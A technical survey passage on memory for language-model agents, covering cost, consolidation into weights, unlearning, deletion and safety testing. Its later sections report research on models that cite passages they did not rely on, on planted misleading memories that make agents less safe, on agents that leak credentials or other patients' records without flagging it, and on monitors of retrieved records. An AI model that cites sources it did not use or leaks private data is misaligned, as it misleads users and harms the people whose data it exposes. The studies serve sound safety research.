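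A system can keep the old value if it clearly marks it as old, but the format affects accuracy. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), an agent answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when each record described its own history in a sentence. It answered only 72 correctly when the old and new values were separate linked records, because the search then returned outdated values too.

### When a dedicated memory is worth having

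If the history fits in the context and the agent will use it only a few times, keeping all of it is a strong default. Because there is no extraction step, no information is lost before the question is asked.

The case for a separate memory grows with the length of the work. Suppose each session adds 5,000 tokens, and the agent rereads everything at the start of the next. Over 200 sessions it reads

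5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 199) ≈ 100 million tokens

An agent that reads a 4,000-token selection from memory about 200 times reads about 0.8 million tokens in total, plus any tokens the system uses to build and maintain the memory. By the end, the full history is a million tokens long and may no longer fit in the model's context window. Saving the key-value cache reduces the computation needed to reread the history but does not remove the limit on its length.

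On LoCoMo, the full version of ContextFact uses about 16,300 fewer tokens per question than reading the whole history. Each pass over the 20,441-token history to build the memory uses as many tokens as the system saves over about 1.25 questions, not counting the text it writes. A memory that needed ten passes would save tokens overall after 13 questions.

The value of a memory also depends on how quickly its contents go out of date. If an agent succeeds with probability V using valid memories, O using outdated ones and N using none, then following memories without checking them helps only if the share that is outdated is below

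(V − N) / (V − O)

In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, this limit is (1 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.23), or 48%. If good documentation raised N to 0.95 and O to 0.40, the limit would fall to about 8%. Memory is therefore most useful for information the agent cannot easily look up, such as a user's preferences or the reasons for a past decision. The agent should check a tool's current settings in the tool itself.

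## Can stored memories be moved into the weights?

Researchers can move much of what a text contains into a model's weights, but exact details are often lost. Most methods also need gradient steps, either for each new text or in advance to train the network that writes the text into the weights.

Moving stored memories into the weights is called consolidation, after the transfer of memories in the brain. Consolidation would let the model answer questions without reading stored text each time. It could also capture a pattern spread over a hundred conversations, which a search that returns only a few records may miss.

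Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, judge consolidation by two measures. The retention rate is the share of its old score that a model keeps on questions the new text should not affect. The other measure is

consolidation rate = (score after the update − score before) / (score with the text in context − score before)

Suppose a model scores 10% on questions about a handbook, 90% with the handbook in its context, and 70% without the handbook after an update. The consolidation rate is 60/80, or 75%.

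### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a student copy of the model, on questions about a text, to match a teacher copy that has the text in its context:

loss = KL(p_teacher(answer | text, question) ‖ p_student(answer | question))

Suppose the text states that the invented metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and the question is whether a Zorvathine spoon stays solid at −15 °C. If the teacher gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.40, the gradient on the student's score for "no" is 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55, so a gradient descent step raises that score. The student learns what the sentence implies for the training questions without ever having the sentence in its input.

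How well distillation works therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Distillation on the exact test question gave 98.8% of the score the model reached with the passage in its context. Distillation on generated questions gave 50.6% with 20 questions per passage and 65.0% with 100. With 100 questions, each passage took more than ten minutes.

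Cortex also generates its own questions. The model writes questions that someone might later ask, then answers them with the text in its context. Training matches the student's internal vectors to the teacher's as well as its output. In one version, each update adds new units to the feed-forward layers and trains only those:

new F(x) = F(x) + D[(Ux) ⊙ SiLU(Gx)]

F is the existing layer. U, G and D hold the new weights, and SiLU is a smooth non-linear function. All earlier weights stay fixed. The training data also include general questions with the original model's answers, to limit forgetting.

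After 50 sequential factual updates to a model with 14 billion weights, Cortex had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%, compared with 22.7% and 96.0% for the editing method AlphaEdit. Cortex's results look much better than the earlier ones for distilling single facts in sequence, although the models and tests differ.

However, each such update makes the model larger. In a model with 40 layers and internal vectors of 5,120 numbers, one new unit per layer adds 3 × 5,120 × 40 ≈ 614,000 weights, or about 1.2 megabytes at 16 bits each. The Zorvathine sentence takes less than 100 bytes as text.

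### Cartridges

A Cartridge is a small key-value cache used in place of a long document. Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They had a model generate conversations about a document, then used context distillation on these conversations to adjust the keys and values in the cache, leaving the model's weights fixed. Training the cache to predict the document's text did not work nearly as well.

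They reported that Cartridges performed as well as putting the full document in context, while using 38.6 times less memory. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, that would shrink the cache for 100,000 tokens from 13.1 gigabytes to about 340 megabytes. Removing a Cartridge restores the original model exactly, so a Cartridge cannot cause lasting forgetting. But each new document requires separate training.

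Other researchers have had less success with Cartridges. When Quek and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, it correctly answered between 0% and 8.6% of questions on three tests, fewer than keyword search on each. One test used a collection of 3,541 documents, so the low scores may reflect the scale of the task or the training settings more than a weakness with single documents.

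### Writing an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, first runs a document through a language model. The hypernetwork attends to the resulting internal vectors and produces two narrow matrices, A and B, for each layer it changes:

new W = W + αBA

Here α is a learned scale. The result is a LoRA adapter, produced without gradient steps. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork beforehand by context distillation on about 3.2 million texts. For a long document, the hypernetwork produces one adapter per chunk and joins them into a larger one.

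On the same 100 SQuAD samples, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6% of the in-context score and took less than a tenth of a second per passage. On longer documents, it reached about 86% of the in-context score on 2WikiMultihopQA, 53% on questions about scientific papers and 48% on MultiFieldQA, a mixed set of documents.

This process can preserve an exact number. In one test, a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" was placed in a long stretch of filler. Retrieval was almost perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, even though the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. But its training used the same question as the test, so it only had to find and keep four digits.

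Charakorn and colleagues also tested the model on questions unrelated to the stored text. With an unrelated book chapter in its context, the model scored 0.175 on SQuAD questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the chapter stored in an adapter from the hypernetwork, it scored 0.126, and with ordinary context distillation it scored 0.203. The hypernetwork had trained only on questions about the stored text, and may have learned to treat every question as being about that text.

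Newer hypernetworks are better but still lose information. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes one that generates all parts of the adapter together. It beats earlier hypernetworks but does worse than a model with the full text in its context. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With the adapter in place of the full text, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, given the correct tokens before each one.

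The model without an adapter predicted about 63% of the tokens, because much of any text is easy to guess. The adapter therefore closed about 22/37, or 59%, of the gap to perfect prediction. The remaining errors probably include many names and numbers. If errors were independent, the model with the adapter would reproduce a 20-token sentence exactly only 0.849²⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. The developers have not yet measured how much the adapters help on real tasks.

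### Memory that learns during use

Test-time training puts a small memory inside the model and changes the memory's weights as the model processes a text. If the memory is a single matrix, one gradient step on its squared error is the delta rule that some models with a fixed-size state use. The distinction between updating a state and taking a gradient step is therefore partly one of terminology here. The update for a memory with several layers has no such short formula, so the model must compute the full gradient during use.

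Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, uses a memory of this larger kind. Its update has two parts:

new U = ηU − θ∇E

new M = (1 − α)M + new U

M stands for the memory's weights and ∇E for the gradient of its error on the current token. A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient, so the memory changes most when something unexpected appears. The factor η carries part of each change forward. If η is 0.5 and a surprising token causes a change of size 1, it also causes changes of 0.5 and 0.25 at the next two tokens, even if those tokens produce no error. The factor α makes old content fade.

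The survey *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) classes both Titans and test-time training layers as memories that form while the model is serving users. The rest of the model stays fixed, which protects its older knowledge. But a memory of fixed size cannot keep every detail of an unlimited text, and the information lasts only if the system saves the memory's weights.

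Another approach is to fine-tune the model itself on a user's history. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, did this with three models of 2 to 7 billion weights. Without access to the text, the models answered 33% to 39% of questions from LoCoMo, the test of long conversations, but only 5% to 8% of those from LongMemEval, whose histories are about 4.5 times longer. The training schedule may explain some of the difference, since the models made eight passes over the shorter histories and only two over the longer ones.

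### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make temporary memories last. Google Research presented it again in October 2026 in *The sleep framework*. The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that receive gradient updates at different intervals. Blocks updated often adapt to recent text, and those updated less often keep information for longer.

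Before a fast block changes, the system computes the block's new weights without applying them. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those, so that the model with the changed fast block gives the same outputs as before. The training uses text the model generates itself. It also rewards the new version for continuing the old version's text with similar meaning and wording. In a second stage, called "dreaming", the system generates more study text about the new information and learns which kinds improve the model's answers.

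Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method on 200 SQuAD passages and 974 questions, with no passages in the context:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that trains on self-generated text | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |
| Sleep | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the generated study text, as in the earlier experiments with synthetic rewrites, and less came from the transfer between blocks. SQuAD answers are often names, dates or short phrases from the passage, and even the best version missed more than half.

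The transfer seems more useful against forgetting. In another test, models learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training. A model without sleep lost most of what it had gained, while a model with three consolidation stages performed nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Models using Cartridges or ordinary fine-tuning each forgot at least one of the languages. The test shows that a model can keep one new skill while learning the next, but it doesn't show how well the model keeps its older general knowledge.

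### Separate memory models

A separate memory model leaves the main model's weights alone. Memory Decoder takes its training signal from kNN-LM, which searches for similar passages and lets their next words vote. A second language model learns to predict the result of that vote:

loss = β · KL(p_retriever ‖ p_memory) + (1 − β) · (−log p_memory(next token))

During use there is no search. The system mixes the memory's probabilities with the main model's, as kNN-LM does.

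Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, applied this to a collection of 207 billion tokens. They saved about 65 candidate tokens for each position, at 6 bytes per candidate, or roughly 80 terabytes of training targets. Adding a memory of 6.9 billion weights to a model with 410 million raised its average on 17 tests from 29.9 to 37.3, compared with 37.2 for a single model with 12 billion weights. But the memory started as an already trained language model and was then trained on another 300 billion tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of imitating retrieval from the value of adding a much stronger language model.

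ResMem, the trained memory module from Han, He and colleagues, learns from a different teacher, the main model with retrieved passages in its context. The memory learns a correction that the system adds to the main model's scores before the softmax, and training measures the error of the combined prediction. This makes a confident answer harder to overturn.

Suppose the main model gives the right name a probability of 0.60 and a wrong name 0.01, while the memory's training target gives them 0.05 and 0.75. An equal average of the probabilities puts the wrong name ahead, by 0.38 to 0.325. If ResMem has learned the same target perfectly and adds its correction at half strength, the relative scores are

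right name: √(0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

wrong name: √(0.01 × 0.75) ≈ 0.09

When Han, He and colleagues gave both designs the same teacher, ResMem's more cautious design kept 96.1% of the main model's correct answers, while the averaging design kept 94.1%. However, ResMem's design corrected only 1.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 2.3% for the averaging design.

Adding a memory module can make a model worse at some questions even when the model's own weights are frozen. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Fusion Memory*, trained a module on Wikipedia text to predict the embeddings of passages that a search would return and feed them into four of the model's layers. With Qwen3-8B, the average score over six question sets rose from 22.7 to 26.5, but the score on WebQuestions fell from 41.8 to 39.5. Updating all the model's weights on the same text lowered the average from 22.7 to 15.1.

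MeMo, from Quek and colleagues, trains a memory model to answer questions in ordinary language. The main model breaks a user's question into smaller ones, sends them to the memory model and combines the answers. To prepare the training data, another model extracts facts and links facts from different documents. To address the reversal curse, it also writes questions that give a description and require the name as the answer. The table shows accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash as the main model. HippoRAG2 is a retrieval system that links passages in a graph.

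| Source of information | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 66.3% | 23.2% | 57.0% |
| MeMo | 66.7% | 53.6% | 60.2% |
| The right documents in context | 88.3% | 60.4% | 73.0% |

MeMo did particularly well on NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts, where a few retrieved passages may not be enough. That result took about 1.28 million training questions for only ten documents. Answers were still better on all three tests when the model was given the right documents, so the memory had lost information or failed to supply it.

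Adding documents to such a memory is also harder than adding records to a datastore. Quek and colleagues trained one memory on each half of the NarrativeQA documents and merged the two memories' weights. This used a third less computation than retraining on everything when the second half arrived, but accuracy fell from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini as the main model and from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen2.5-32B.

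### Sparse memories inside the network

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table of trained keys and values. For each token, it finds the few keys closest to a query and returns a weighted mix of their values. It can build a million keys by pairing half-keys from two lists of 1,000 each, so the search begins with 2,000 comparisons instead of a million.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, still takes gradient steps but changes only a few slots in this table. It picks slots that the new text uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses. Looking up an old fact returns the same result if none of the slots it uses have changed.

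If each fact is stored in k of N slots chosen at random, two facts share k²/N slots on average. With 32 slots out of a million, that is about 0.001. After 1,000 new facts, an old fact would share about one of its 32 slots with them. In practice, the slots are not random, and related facts share more of them, so some interference remains.

Lin and colleagues used Natural Questions to test how much older knowledge a model lost when it learned new facts. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, for a similar amount of new learning. This is some of the most direct evidence that limiting an update to a few memory slots reduces forgetting.

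DeepSeek's Engram looks up table entries by the identities of the latest tokens, so the words "liquid nitrogen" always lead to the same entries. Huang, Xie and colleagues class it as a memory that forms before deployment and then stays fixed, so it does not learn new facts by itself. The editing method EngramEdit shows that such a table can still be changed later.

### What a verbatim store adds

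Suri and Manocha's system, CLAM, combines a hypernetwork with a store of the original text. The hypernetwork processes a user's conversations one at a time and carries a fixed-size state Q between them:

new Q = normalise((1 − g)Q + gx)

Here x is what the hypernetwork extracts from the latest conversation, and g controls how much of it replaces the old content. The final state becomes an adapter of about 7 megabytes, regardless of the number of conversations. When a question arrives, an embedding search also finds the five pieces of the original conversations closest to it and adds them to the context. Building the memory takes about 10 seconds and no gradient steps, compared with about 200 seconds for Mem0.

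The table shows results on LoCoMo with Mistral 7B. Open-domain questions combine what a speaker has said with general knowledge.

| Memory | All questions | Questions about time | Open-domain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 23.8% | 10.3% | 37.5% |
| Original text only | 47.7% | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| Both | 55.3% | 39.6% | 55.2% |

The other two models showed the same pattern. The adapter did better than the text search on questions that need a general picture of a person, but much worse on questions about dates and the order of events. On LongMemEval, adding the adapter to the text raised accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, too little to establish a benefit with 173 questions.

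On LoCoMo, the adapter helped most on questions where the search missed the evidence, adding 12 to 15 points. When Suri and Manocha always supplied the right passages, it still added about 5 points with the two smaller models but only 0.1 with Mistral.

Some of these gains may not come from memory. The model could learn how to answer this type of question from a fixed part of the adapter that is the same for every user. With Mistral, an adapter whose state was reset before each conversation scored 24.1% on its own, slightly more than the 23.8% it scored when the state was carried over. There is therefore little sign that Mistral's adapter accumulated useful information across conversations. Both benchmarks contain only questions about the stored conversations, so they do not test the model's older knowledge.

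Lack of space probably does not explain the lost details. With long training, models can store 2 bits per weight. At that density, the 3.54 million weights in the adapter for Qwen3-4B could hold about 885 kilobytes, while a LoCoMo conversation is roughly 80 kilobytes of text. But models reached that density after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whereas the hypernetwork has to write the whole history in one pass.

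Like a system that writes summaries, the hypernetwork has to choose what to keep before anyone asks a question. In Charakorn and colleagues' test, distillation recovered much more of a passage's benefit when the model could train on the question in advance. If the original text is stored instead, the relevant details can be chosen after the question arrives.

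## Can memory outside the weights be checked, corrected and deleted?

A person can search a datastore and read, correct or delete its records. None of this is straightforward for a fact stored in the weights. But deleting a record removes the information completely only if the system has no other copies and the model never learned the same fact in training.

| Task | In a datastore | In the weights |
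|---|---|---|
| Find an item | Search the records and read them | Question the model, although a missing answer doesn't prove that the fact is absent |
| Trace an answer | Log the records that the search returned | Estimate the influence of training examples, or retrain without them |
| Correct an item | Edit the record | Train further or edit the weights, with possible damage to other facts |
| Remove an item | Delete the record and its copies | Retrain without the source, or use an unlearning method that may only hide the item |

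Han and colleagues likewise rate non-parametric memory strongest for tracking sources, controlling access and logging deletions, and parametric memory weakest for auditing and deletion.

### Keeping risky text out of the weights

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built a system around this difference. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on only public-domain text and material under permissive software licences. Copyrighted books, news and private emails went into a datastore, which the model searched using the kNN-LM method. If an owner objects, the operator can delete their text from the datastore without retraining the model.

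The datastore lowered SILO's average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0 on eight kinds of text that its training data covered poorly. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on legally riskier text, scored 11.3. The test favoured SILO somewhat, because each kind of text had its own datastore of similar documents.

To test deletion, Min and colleagues measured how well the system predicted each Harry Potter book. Average perplexity was 12.9 when the datastore contained the other six books, 16.5 when it contained none of them, and 17.4 with no datastore. Deleting the series therefore removed most of the datastore's benefit, and the rest presumably came from other books. The researchers could also trace predictions to their sources. When the system predicted "Azkaban" in the sixth novel, its closest match was a passage from the fourth that continued with the same word.

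The model can still copy from a text while it remains in the datastore. Min and colleagues caution that SILO lowers legal risk but does not remove it.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) replaces the datastore with removable expert modules. Each owner trains a module on private data and shares only its weights. This protects the data only partly, because weights trained on a text can reveal parts of it. In a test that sampled 10,000 mathematics documents, the extraction rate was 0.7% with the mathematics module included. For sensitive data, *FlexOlmo* recommends differential privacy, a training method that formally limits what a model can reveal about its data.

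Co-LMLM was trained to keep facts in its datastore rather than its weights, so deleting an entry can make it forget a fact. Feldman and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. After the deletions, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on the forgotten facts from that of a model that had never learned them. The deletions did not reduce general ability, whereas a method that changed the weights did.

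### Removing facts from the weights

Unlearning methods try to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success strictly. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, complete removal requires

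I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, so the condition means that the weights give no help at all in choosing between the two years.

To estimate how much information remained, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to five groups of unrelated facts, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, retraining on four groups could not teach the model the facts in the fifth. With three unlearning methods, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. Guessing earns some marks on these multiple-choice questions, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower, but the methods had still mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

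Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested twenty published methods on agents that had learned invented personal details. They looked for these details in the agents' reasoning, tool calls, search results and summaries as well as their final answers. None demonstrably removed the details from the weights. The most successful intervention corrupted the model's input and left the information in the weights. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced leaks from 68.2% of queries to 0.3%.

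Yu and colleagues also put the details in the prompt or a searchable store instead. Standard tests of the weights then found nothing, but the Llama agent revealed the details on 22% to 86% of queries. These figures include raw search results, which a user might never see. The leaks are not surprising, since nobody had deleted the stored details, but they show that testing the weights alone cannot rule out leaks from the whole agent.

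Developers can remove information from the weights more easily if they plan for it before training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared units, which were active for every article, and 8,000 "sink" units, of which each article activated its own random set of 100. Updates from other articles kept changing the shared units, so facts found in only one article were stored mainly in that article's sinks.

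Switching off an article's sinks sharply reduced the model's knowledge of facts found only in that article, but preserved its knowledge of facts that also appeared in other articles. The model then closely matched one retrained without the article. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method. With the books' sinks switched off, the new model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them.

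Switching off the sinks does not erase what they contain. Setting their weights to zero would, but articles share sinks. Each permanent deletion would destroy 100 of the 8,000, or 1.25%, and after 55 deletions the share still working would be about

(1 − 0.0125)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5

The method therefore suits many reversible removals better than many permanent ones. Developers must also decide before training what counts as a separate source. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested larger models.

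### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting one record from a datastore is easy, but the information may exist elsewhere. If a user gives an agent a private code and later deletes the message, the code may remain in a summary the agent has already written. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *AfterDeleteBench*, using invented codes and summaries that repeated the original messages word for word. After they deleted the message, a single question recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B in about two-thirds of cases. Agents that had not received the code never produced it.

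In another test, the memory contained only the parts of each code, in separate records, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases, so searching for exact copies would not have been enough.

Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery of a deleted message to zero by also deleting every summary based on it and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining records. This worked because their system had a complete list of each summary's sources, which many real systems lack.

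Agents can create many such copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes one run in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also survive in unused database pages, search indexes and backups. One version of the memory system Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

Some systems "forget" records without deleting them. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the most common approach gives records less weight as they age, so the right query can still find them. Saved key-value caches and adapters made from a text are also copies of its content. If a laboratory corrects the melting point of the invented metal Zorvathine in its handbook, it also has to replace any caches and adapters made from the old version.

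The model may also have learned the fact in training, and deleting the record does not remove it from the weights. SILO avoids this problem only for text that was never in its training data. Even Co-LMLM could still produce some facts with its datastore switched off.

### When a citation is not the source of an answer

Citations are harder to trust when the same knowledge is in both a model's weights and its external memory. The model can write an answer from its weights and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful.

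Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for answers that came from the model's weights by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, and asking the question again. If the model still gave the old date, it had relied on its weights rather than the passages. The share of answers from the weights ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion weights, 89% to 100% of these answers still had a citation.

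The rate depended on how far the new date was from the old one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an implausible passage can be sensible, but citing it as the source is still misleading. Qwen2.5-14B handled the conflict better in about a quarter of the cases, giving both dates and writing that the source seemed wrong.

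The test makes the passage disagree with the weights, which ordinary passages usually don't do. When the two agree, either could be enough to produce the answer, and the test cannot show which one did.

Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at detecting answers that came from the model's weights instead of the cited passage. In ordinary use this is unavoidable, because the passage often supports the answer too. But in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the answers, so a better checker should have detected them.

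The best of ten methods for detecting answers that came from the weights compared the probability of the disputed words with and without the passages. Given one answer from the weights and one from the passages, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. Abbas and colleagues considered this too inaccurate to act on, because answers from the weights are rare and false alarms would therefore be common.

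### Planted entries and private ones

Memory that is easier to edit is also easier to tamper with. A planted or altered entry may influence every later task that retrieves it, and a test of the weights would not detect the tampering. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of ordinary and misleading memories over several rounds and found that the agents became substantially less safe. Fixed warnings in the prompt were not a sufficient defence.

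Stored records can also expose private information to the wrong person. A datastore can check a user's permissions before a record reaches the model, whereas ordinary weights have no separate permission for each fact. But stricter limits can make the agent less useful. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a recall policy that reduced leaks but also made the agent withhold more of the information it was allowed to share.

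### Testing an agent whose memory grows

When developers test a model before release, they cannot include the memories it will collect in use. Two agents with identical weights may behave differently after a month with different users. Testing every combination of notes is impractical, since a search that returns five of 1,000 notes could return about 8 trillion different sets.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how behaviour changes as memory grows. They first ran email agents on a mailbox from the American energy company Enron, dating from before its collapse. Safety violations accumulated for agents with and without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved its contents after every 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions each time. They counted a violation only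 if the answer with memory was unsafe, the same model's answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, violations generally became more common as memory grew. The rate reached roughly 30% to 50% with memory designs that searched broadly, but was often 10% to 20% and stayed fairly flat with a design that kept only recent exchanges. In one example, an assistant answered a diabetic patient's question using another patient's records, although nobody had tampered with the memory. Shuffling the earlier interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

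The researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates do not show how often violations happen in everyday use. A random set of questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also does not give the net effect on safety, because it excludes cases in which memory prevented a violation.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that work with files and software tools. They gave the agents up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes and checked whether the agents exposed passwords or other credentials during 20 tasks. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, although 20 tasks are too few for precise estimates. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. Newer models have since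 replaced those tested.

A monitor that checked the retrieved records before the model answered caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of warnings that are right, were 0.692 and 0.573. The precision is then roughly

F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) ≈ 54% and 40%

After a warning, the system can remove the suspect records or answer without memory, so each false alarm may leave the user without some useful information.

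Because the memory is separate from the weights, an operator can also save a copy of it and repeat safety tests as the memory grows. If the agent's behaviour changes, the operator can remove records from the copy to find which ones are responsible.
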